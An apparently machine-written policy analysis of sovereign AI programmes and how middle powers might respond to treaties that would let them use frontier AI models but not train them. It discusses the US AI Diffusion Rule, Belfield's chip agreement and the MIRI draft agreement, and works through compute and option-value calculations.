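# Sovereign AI programmes and whether middle powers would accept a deployer-only status

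## Developing, hosting and deploying frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of them. Some proposals for international AI agreements would formalise this concentration by allowing only a few states to continue developing frontier models. The rest would have deployer-only status, meaning they could legally use frontier models but not train them.

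India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, France and Japan are among the governments now paying for data centres and domestically trained models, usually under the label "sovereign AI". Some of that spending may preserve the option to develop frontier models later, which deployer-only status would remove. No government is known to have been formally asked to accept that status, so evidence about how governments would respond comes from what they build, what their officials say in public, and how states behaved under older treaties with two classes of member.

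### From chips to users

The American company xAI released Grok 4 in 2025. It trained the model at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, on H100 chips from the American designer Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the resources behind AI models. Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Frontier AI therefore depends on Taiwan, although Taiwan does not develop frontier models.

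During training, the chips process a very large body of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The final parameters are called the model's weights. A developer state is one on whose territory companies train a frontier model.

The company then decides what to do with the weights. xAI kept Grok 4's weights and sold access to the model over the internet. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as an open-weight release (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on local data. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 does not make a country a developer state, because the expensive part of the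 training took place in someone else's data centre.

Running a finished model for users is called inference, and it takes a great deal of compute (processing power, counted in chips or in total calculations). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research. A state deploys a frontier model when its ministries, companies or residents use it, wherever the chips are. A state hosts the model when the chips that run it are in its territory, whoever owns them. If a hospital in Nairobi sends queries to a data centre in Texas, Kenya is a deployer and the United States is the host.

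A state can host the chips used to train a frontier model without controlling the training. The Emirati company G42 plans a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that it will operate with several American companies. If one of those companies trained a frontier model there, the UAE would be a developer state by territory, though it might have no say over the weights. Chinese developers are in the reverse position. They access about 1 million of their 4.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit equal to the capacity of one H100 chip) through foreign cloud services, according to an Institute for Progress study described in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. A treaty that classified states by where the chips are would treat both cases differently from one that classified them by who controls the training.

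### Measuring a training run

Governments and analysts usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The estimate needs four quantities, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply together:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × training time

The share of peak matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In large runs it typically lies between 30% and 50%, according to the methods page Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them running at 40% of peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

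10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which the cluster in the example could have completed in two months. Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, took about 5 × 10^26 operations and would have taken the same cluster four years.

A second method estimates training compute without hardware details. For most language models, the number of operations used in training is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. One example is A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom trained from scratch with South Korean government support. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the model has 33 billion parameters active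 at any one time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, using at most 1,536 chips over about 73 days. Its training compute was therefore about 2 × 10^24 operations (6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion).

| Model | Country of developer | Estimated operations | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 2 × 10^24 | 6 days |
| Aramco Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 days |
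| Mistral Large 2 | France | 2.1 × 10^25 | 61 days |
| GPT-4 | United States | 2.1 × 10^25 | 61 days |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5 × 10^26 | about 4 years |

Most of these numbers are rough. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time. It cites the resulting estimate as an example of its "speculative" category, where the true value could plausibly be about 30 times higher or lower. It based its Grok 4 estimate on public statements by xAI that it calls vague. A.X K1 and Grok 4 differ by a factor of about 250, so a gap would remain even if the estimates were far off, but the estimates don't show a difference between Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4.

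There is no known public estimate of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, a 2026 training run would use more than 10^27 operations. It may not have held for every model, since Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

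Training compute is a limited measure because, as Epoch AI points out, it covers only the final run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when the experiments before that run are counted. A state that could pay for one run of Grok 4's size would still need chips and people for the experiments that developers use to decide which run is worth doing.

### Which states train frontier models

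In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models that had probably been trained with at least 10^25 operations. American or Chinese developers had made 30 of them. Of the other three, two came from the French company Mistral and one from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. By then xAI had trained Grok 3 with roughly 20 times the compute of Mistral Large 2, so a model on the list was not necessarily at the frontier. In August 2026 Dror Poleg charted the models in Epoch AI's database by country and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the estimated training compute at the frontier.

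Total compute, for training and inference together, is also concentrated, though the degree depends on how it is counted. The most common figure is that the United States and China have 90% of it. Woodward and Rogoyski take this from CNAS, which took it from Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate that the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters and China 15%. The figure therefore rests on a single estimate that is now well over a year old. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

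By that newer count, all other countries together received about 18%, more than China did. Yet only China among them trains models close to the frontier, probably because dozens of countries share the 18% and few have a company that could gather enough chips for one of the largest training runs. Researchers at Oxford found AI data centres in only 33 countries, and centres suited to training advanced models in 24, according to a 2025 summary in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. Smuggling also makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered the country illegally by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of its total.

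Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of their chips are outside the United States. The companies that train the models often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that date. A middle power can therefore host a large data centre and still have little compute that it could redirect to its own training run.

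### Middle powers and sovereign AI

Middle powers are the states whose consent would matter most to a two-class agreement. In AI policy, Chatham House, the London institute, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI is developed, used and governed. The definition can include states as different as India, which has an enormous domestic market, and the UAE, which has capital and energy.

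"Sovereign AI" is harder to define. Chatham House uses it to mean a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. CNAS defines a sovereign AI project as one that a government backs with substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data and ties to national strategic interests. Woodward and Rogoyski note that people have used the older term "digital sovereignty" for anything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers in public procurement, and that "sovereign AI" inherits this ambiguity. Participants at a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment arrived at a more modest reading. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that most governments' aim is better described as "AI agency", the ability to make choices that serve the national interest. These governments pursue it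 through assured access to foreign models, with some domestic capacity in reserve.

Nobody in this literature thinks any country can be fully self-sufficient in AI, even the United States, which depends on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. The workable definition of sovereign AI is therefore control over some of the chips, data centres, data, models and skills that a country's AI depends on, and the useful question is which of these to control.

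Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, write this down as an index. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and the fit of its AI with local languages and values (N), and then add the scores up:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights w sum to 1 and represent a government's priorities. If they are equal, a country with full marks on everything except models, where it has none, scores 0.75. A state could therefore accept deployer-only status and remain fairly sovereign. In practice it would score higher, because it could still run and adapt foreign models and so earn part of the score for M. But the result depends on the weights. A government that cares mainly about being able to build its own models would put most of the weight on M, and for that government the same treaty would remove most of what it means by sovereignty. Governments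 that might sign and governments that would refuse thus disagree about the weights, and the formula can't be used to decide which weighting is right.

Singh and Sengupta also point out that a state can seek sovereignty over training, inference or both. Most programmes concentrate on inference. CNAS finds that most countries with model projects fine-tune an open-weight model and see sovereignty chiefly as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home without a foreign company's permission. Deployer-only status would leave most of that ability intact. It would affect the smaller group of governments that want to train frontier models or want the ability to do so.

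### Deployer in fact, by policy and by law

People discussing sovereign AI often conflate three different situations because, in each one, a country uses frontier models but doesn't train any.

A country is a deployer in practice when it lacks the means to train a frontier model. Nearly every country is in this position today, and CNAS (2026) reports that most governments consider it unrealistic to build a competitive model from scratch. More chips, cheaper training methods or a few hundred returning engineers could change a country's position without any decision by a foreign government, unless that government controls the sale of the chips.

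A deployer by policy has chosen to spend its money elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption of AI can matter more than sovereignty over it for countries that are not already at the technological frontier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies, one of which is to align with one of the two AI superpowers. A government that did so and relied on its partner's models would be a deployer by policy. The choice carries risks. In June 2026, for example, a US export directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. But a new cabinet can reverse the policy in its next budget.

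A state has deployer-only status in the strict sense if it has accepted a legal obligation not to train frontier models. The obligation holds even if the state later acquires the chips, money and will to train them. A new government inherits it and must comply, negotiate a change, withdraw from the agreement or break it.

No international agreement assigns middle powers a deployer-only status. The closest precedent was an American export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, which sorted the world into three tiers. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, gave countries under an arms embargo almost no access, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. The rule limited exports but did not forbid middle-tier countries to train models with the chips they had, and those countries did not consent to their placement. The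 Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

Defenders of the framework played down the harm to middle-tier countries, and their argument is likely to return in any negotiation over deployer-only status. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identified the underlying assumption that few of those countries had ever been serious contenders in AI, so they did not need as much compute. That assumption describes countries that were deployers in practice, but it was used to support a legal limit. Even if it was accurate in 2025, it could not show that the limit would do those countries no harm, because the limit would have applied equally to a country that became a contender later. When a government lacks the means to train a frontier model, the burden of a deployer-only treaty falls almost entirely on its successors.

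## Ways of classing states as deployers

Deployer-only status could be mild or severe, depending on how a treaty defined it. The drafters would have to decide which states belong to the class, how long they stay in it and which training runs they must give up. The example of Norland, an invented country, shows what each decision changes. In 2027, when the treaty takes effect, Norland has 40,000 chips with the same speed and efficiency as those in the example cluster above. Its largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A new data centre will bring its total to 200,000 chips in 2030.

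### Membership, duration and scope

The drafters could classify states by a cutoff date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 reserves nuclear-weapon status for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. An AI treaty could likewise define developer states as those where someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations before 2027. Norland would not qualify, whatever it built later. Negotiators would need to announce the date after it had passed. Otherwise, with a year's notice, Norland or any other state with a similar cluster could qualify, since Norland's 40,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days.

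A measured threshold would classify Norland by what it has now. It would have to measure something that deployers are allowed to accumulate, such as chips. Training-run size wouldn't work, because a deployer could never legally do a run large enough to qualify as a developer. If any state with 150,000 chips counted as a developer, Norland would change class in 2030. Governments just below the threshold would then have a reason to buy chips they didn't otherwise need.

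Negotiators could avoid measurement by naming the developer states in an annex. Norland's position would then depend more on its diplomacy than its chips. A powerful ally might get it added, or the listed states might leave it off even after it had overtaken one of them.

Whichever method the drafters chose, the status could be permanent, renewable or open to graduation. If it were permanent, Norland could use its 200,000 chips only to run models and to train small ones. If it lasted ten years and then needed renewal, Norland would have to wait until 2037, but it could threaten to vote against renewal and would have a reason to keep its engineers in the meantime. If states could graduate by meeting conditions on security and inspection, Norland might start a frontier run as soon as its data centre opened. Norland could rely less on that promise if existing developer states judged the conditions,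 because they would be deciding whether to admit a competitor.

The last choice is between banning all large training runs in deployer states and banning only those without a licence. Under a licensing system, Norland could apply to train one model. If American and Chinese companies needed the same licence from the same body, Norland would not have deployer-only status, since everyone would face the same rule. A treaty can also avoid classes by setting one limit for all its members. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft text, does this with a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power that no state party may exceed.

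Any of these versions needs a threshold that separates large training runs from ordinary ones, but the capability a fixed threshold allows would rise over time. According to an estimate cited in a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developers have historically needed about a third as many operations each year as the year before to reach a given level of capability. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations in 2030 would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 2.7 × 10^27 in 2027. Norland's permitted models would therefore improve considerably. But if frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 125 times larger in 2030 than in 2027, and Norland would fall further behind the frontier.

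### The AI Diffusion Rule

The three-tier US export rule of January 2025 used a named list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies from the 18 favoured allies could generally obtain the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The bureau, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, said it had chosen places whose governments worked to prevent the technology from being diverted and whose firms would use AI to advance shared security interests. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the capped middle tier contained about 120 countries.

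France and Japan were on the favoured list, while India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier. The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so a data centre company in Poland faced a cap that a competitor in Germany did not, although both operated in the single market.

The commonly reported cap of 50,000 chips per country is converted from the rule's limit of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed on which one H100 scores 15,840. The limit equals about 49,900 H100s for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The bureau could double a country's allocation if its government gave suitable security assurances. Individual buyers could also import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

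Companies in the middle tier could avoid the country cap by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting vetting and strict security requirements. A validated company received its own allocation in each country where it operated, and that allocation rose every quarter until 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that a validated company's chips would not count against the host country's cap. The table converts these allocations into H100s and shows the largest training run they could support in 100 days, using the same assumptions as the example cluster.

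| Allocation | H100 chips | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Country, 2025–27 | 49,900 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Country with security assurances, 2025–27 | 99,700 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| One validated company, early 2025 | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| One validated company, late 2026 | 269,700 | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| One validated company, 2027 | 319,700 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

A middle-tier country at its basic cap could have trained a model with about eight times the compute of Mistral Large 2. It could have matched Grok 4 in about 290 days. These figures are upper limits because they assume that a country would put every chip it was allowed to import into one cluster and use none to serve users. Even so, the rule would have slowed the middle tier without making it deployer-only. A country with a validated company could have come even closer to the frontier.

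The bureau's stated aim was closer to deployer-only status than its caps were. It wrote that its licensing policy would let these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". It sized the allocations for validated companies to support clusters about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. If the bureau had kept updating the allocations to maintain that gap, middle-tier companies could have trained ever larger models but could not have caught up by buying American chips.

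The rule also restricted middle-tier companies from getting around the caps by renting chips in allied countries. Importers there who used the licence exemption had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent such a company enough compute to train a closed model with more than 10^26 operations. Large American and allied cloud companies could still build data centres in the middle tier. They had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and the listed allied countries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and the rule's text allowed no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. A middle-tier country could therefore have hosted many more chips than its national cap allowed, but foreign companies would have owned them.

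Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than the same threshold of 10^26 operations required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse for destinations outside the favoured list. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. If an Indian company had used India's whole allocation to train a closed model with 1.7 × 10^26 operations, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. The bureau exempted open-weight models, so the company could have published the weights for anyone to download. The bureau also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open-weight model.

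The rule placed no new restrictions on access to models over the internet, so users in the middle tier could have kept using the most advanced American models even though the weights and the largest clusters stayed elsewhere. The bureau presented this as a benefit because it gave users access to the models' capabilities without the risk that someone would steal the weights. But a government worried about losing access would have been relying on a foreign company's servers.

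The bureau set country allocations only until 2027 and planned to review later allocations each year with other American departments. It accepted public comments until 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. Shortly before that deadline, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would publish a formal notice of repeal and later a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The caps were therefore never tested, and nobody knows how many governments would have offered security assurances to double their allocation or how many would have looked for chips elsewhere.

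### Belfield's chip agreement and allied project

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer states" and "dependent states", but they use the terms only as shorthand. Proposals for new agreements tend to sort states in other ways, which affect who can develop frontier models. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would sort them by whether they comply with safety rules.

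In the terms used above, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is a licensing system with graduation. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that an international agency had not found to comply with its safeguards. To comply, a country would need to regulate frontier training at home and track its chips. Its regulator might require companies to submit risk assessments before large training runs, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them. A country that failed could try again, since exclusion "does not have to be permanent". In principle, Norland could train a frontier model in 2030 if the agency had found it compliant.

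The agreement could still work like a two-class treaty for a state that was slow to qualify. Advanced chips lose their value for frontier training within a few years, as Belfield points out, so a country that could not buy new ones would soon fall behind even if it kept its old ones. He also thinks only five chip-producing states would need to take part actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They could impose the restriction on all other states without those states' consent. Japan supplies essential equipment, so it would be in a much stronger position than most middle powers.

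Belfield accepts that critics could accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of creating an "unfair divide" between states that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He predicts that the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both large chip importers, could resent restrictions, though neither had faced such an agreement when he wrote. He replies to critics that American export controls already affect the whole market and seem likely to continue, so under an agreement excluded states would at least know what they had to do to regain access. That argument is more persuasive for China, which the controls already shut out of the market for the best chips, than for a country that can buy them today and would face a new condition.

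A later stage would make the restriction technical as well as legal. Belfield describes chips that would stop working, or slow down, unless they regularly received cryptographically signed approval from another party. Several parties could also share control, so that a frontier run would start only if all of them approved it. If Norland bought such chips and then left the agreement, it might own 200,000 processors that it could not use. Who held the signing keys would therefore matter a great deal, and Belfield lists these features as needing further research.

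Belfield's paper also proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training jointly, in a public-private partnership with companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. He has liberal democracies in mind as allies and mentions the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. France could take part through the EU. India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among his examples. If members trained frontier models only through the partnership, each would give up its own national option in return for a share in the joint one. States outside the partnership would keep a legal right to train their own models, as long as they could obtain chips.

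Members might not be equal either. Belfield's main model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, which grouped members into three tiers by financial contribution. A member's tier affected how much technology it received and when it got its aircraft. A French or Japanese government that joined an AI project on similar terms could pay for frontier development without getting much control over the resulting models.

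Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. In his judgement, it ranks first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. His case for its legitimacy is that several democratic governments would share the decisions, but this does little to answer a complaint from the Indian or Saudi government that it had no part in them. The proposal also assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge clusters. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, would weaken the case for the project.

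### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping frontier training everywhere. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue that AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards such systems, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the agreement's first article is modelled on the NPT's. But the agreement departs from that treaty by applying the same training limits to its two most powerful members as to everyone else.

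Under those limits, parties could not train any model with more than 10^24 operations, and they would need approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. All five models in the previous section's table exceed the upper limit, including South Korea's A.X K1. Norland's 40,000 chips could reach it in about 17 hours. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they say negotiators could change it.

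The draft would also cap further training of existing models at a lower level, 10^23 operations. This would affect the many sovereign AI programmes that fine-tune open-weight models. The Diffusion Rule allowed at least 2 × 10^25 operations of extra training on published weights, 200 times as much, before its export controls applied. Under the MIRI draft, a ministry could still fine-tune a model on a modest amount of local text, but it would need permission above 10^22 operations and could use only approved techniques. It could also keep running existing models, and the draft would permit specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

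To enforce the limits, the coalition would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. At the efficiency of the example cluster, they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and nearly five years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for a prohibited run. Nearly every national AI data centre would be well above this threshold and would have to admit inspectors. Besides large training runs, a middle power would have to give up part of its academic research, because the agreement would ban some work on AI algorithms that could let developers do more with the same compute.

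With equal limits, the draft would make every member a deployer of existing frontier models. But states with identical rights under the agreement could be in very different positions, because a freeze would preserve their initial differences for as long as it lasted. American and Chinese companies would keep the most capable models, and nobody could lawfully train a replacement. Norland could still run its own weaker model or, with the owner's permission, an American or Chinese one.

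Power over the agreement would also be unequal. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would set overall policy, appoint the head of the technical body and approve special inspections. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join later, and the council could invite some of them to take part in its discussions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council reflects who leads in AI and makes the agreement easier to amend. A middle power would have no vote, even on changes to the limits on its own research, unless the council admitted it.

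Norland would not keep the option of developing a frontier model by refusing to join. The coalition would deny AI chips to non-members, beginning with export controls, and could turn to sanctions or other means of disrupting a project it considered dangerous. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without universal membership if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join eventually, given American and Chinese influence and growing concern about the risks. One reason for caution, which they mention in a footnote to their draft, is that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing the NPT.

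The restrictions would have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems and other conditions are met, possibly including a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, but they leave the details open. Under the draft's voting rules, the council could lift the restrictions only if both the United States and China agreed, so either could keep Norland from resuming development.

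## The option to develop a frontier model, and its price

Norland has never trained a frontier model, so deployer-only status would not end any existing frontier training, but Norland would lose the option to start later. Governments preserve that option by spending now on chips, power, staff and smaller models. How much Norland would lose under the treaty would depend on whether this spending had given it a real ability to develop a frontier model, and on how much that option was worth.

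### What a state needs to start later

Chips are the largest expense. In a 2024 breakdown of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. Woodward and Rogoyski treat a cluster of 100,000 chips as the basic unit of frontier training in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3–5 billion and draws 130–180 megawatts, according to the consultancy figures they use. A state that doesn't own that many chips needs a supplier it can trust to deliver them when it decides to start development.

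A stock of chips loses value even if nobody uses it. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If Norland bought 1% of one quarter's total and then stopped, at that growth rate its chips would equal 0.16% of the quarterly total two years later.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Its power and cooling can take years to install, but a grid connection still works ten years later, and other industries can use it in the meantime. However, Chatham House reports that the power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year, so a site that was just large enough in 2026 would supply a quarter of what a developer needed in 2028.

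People who have trained large models are hard to keep. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about twice what their counterparts at the Chinese developer DeepSeek earn, even after adjusting for living costs. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, which grew out of British research. Google bought it for around $500 million in 2014, and a steady stream of British AI researchers then moved to the United States or left universities for industry.

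Skills also go out of date. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. A team that last trained a large model in 2023 would have no practice with the methods of the last two, so the only reliable way to keep the skills current is to keep training models.

Training data loses its value slowly. A good collection of Hindi or Arabic text would still be useful in five years, though newer training methods also need tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. Yet governments have neglected data, and only 9% of the 185 projects in the CNAS index focus on it.

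Setting money aside does not solve the problem, because the cost of a frontier training run rises much faster than any fund grows. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had risen by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a fund that could pay for one run in 2026 would cover about 40% of a run in 2027 and 17% in 2028.

### Smaller models and inference capacity

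The option to develop a frontier model is easy to confuse with a smaller national model or the capacity to run other developers' models, both of which cost less.

By June 2026 CNAS had counted 21 government-backed projects to train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The government-backed models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did better than Meta's Llama Scout. Apertus is good evidence that Switzerland has people who can train a model, but not that it could obtain the chips for a frontier run or that the same team could manage one.

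The hardware a ministry needs to run one of the best open-weight models falls even further short of what it would need to train one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If those chips matched the ones in the example cluster, they would need about 600 years to complete Grok 4's training run.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most states should buy cheaper capabilities and not try to develop a frontier model. They estimate that enough domestic inference capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A national model fine-tuned from an open-weight one would cost less than $10 million, and a programme to test models and train staff would cost tens of millions a year. They consider frontier training out of reach for a state starting with little. They also conclude that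 no state outside the United States and China, even among those with the largest budgets, is credibly on the way to an independent frontier capability. They published the paper as a draft before peer review, and they describe their costs as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Their main example is the United Kingdom, which has strong AI research but no frontier developer of its own. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of its public programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. In their reading, the British government is paying for inference capacity, testing, national models and skills, and does not claim that this will put Britain level with the frontier. Deployer-only status would bar Britain from developing a frontier model, which its government is not currently paying to do, at least on its own.

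### An illustrative calculation

Suppose Norland's government has to decide whether to keep its option to develop a frontier model. The amounts below are invented, in billions of dollars, and undiscounted. Keeping the option costs 5. There is a 10% chance that developing the model becomes worthwhile, perhaps because Norland loses access to foreign models. Developing it would then cost 100 and bring benefits of 200.

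value of the option = 0.1 × (200 − 100) = 10

The option is worth 10 and costs 5, so Norland should keep it. In the 90% of cases where Norland doesn't train a model, it loses only the 5 it has already paid.

Suppose that foreign suppliers would refuse to sell chips to Norland in 60% of the cases where it needed the option. It could then train a frontier model in only 40% of those cases.

value of the option = 0.1 × 0.4 × (200 − 100) = 4

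Norland would be paying 5 for an option worth 4, so it should stop. The option would break even at a refusal rate of 50%. With no refusals, it would be worth keeping if the chance of needing it were above 5%.

Middle powers would probably demand more compensation if the treaty were negotiated after they had built their data centres. If Norland had not yet spent the 5, giving up the option would cost it a net 5 in the first case and save it 1 in the second. If it had already spent the money, it would lose the full 10 in the first case and the full 4 in the second.

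Two adjustments could reverse the second result. A cautious government might pay 5 for an option worth 4, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. It might also argue that if hospitals and ministries used the chips while Norland waited, the option itself might cost only 2, the extra expense of being ready to train.

### How realistic the inputs are

The 10% is a guess, and there is no known published estimate. The closest event so far is the US directive of June 2026. The US Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June, and foreign users regained access to the more widely used of the two models on 1 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Nobody could have trained a replacement in 19 days, so the relevant probability is the chance of a cut-off lasting a year or more, which is lower than the chance of any cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski accept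 that the episode might be an aberration, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a measure once they have shown it works.

The cost of 100 is too high for a single frontier model but plausible for staying at the frontier for a few years. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), which models scenarios rather than measuring actual spending, estimates that a frontier training run costs roughly $1.5 billion in 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If Norland's share fell in the same range, a $1.5 billion final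 run would imply about $7–16 billion of total R&D compute spending.

Staying at the frontier costs much more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Both amounts include the cost of serving customers, but Norland would also have to serve its users to get any benefit from its model. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, $100 billion would last about two years.

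The price also depends on when Norland acts. In the *Memory Scarcity* scenarios, the compute used for a frontier run grows 2.5-fold a year while the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if memory chips stay scarce. Over four years the cost of one run becomes:

1.5 × (2.5 × 0.75)^4 ≈ $18 billion, or 1.5 × (2.5 × 0.9)^4 ≈ $38 billion

Applying Denain and Wu's shares to the lower result gives a research cost of $80–190 billion in 2030. At the top of that range, the benefit of $200 billion would exceed the cost by only $10 billion, and the option would be worth $1 billion.

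Actual costs may be rising more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive training run on record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about doubled each year. But his chart probably misses the closed models of 2026.

The benefit of 200 is the hardest input to defend. It should count only the extra benefit over whatever Norland would use instead, so it depends on the frontier premium, which is how much more useful the best models are than cheaper alternatives. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Norland could download a model only four months behind the frontier, it would gain little from spending 100 to develop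 its own.

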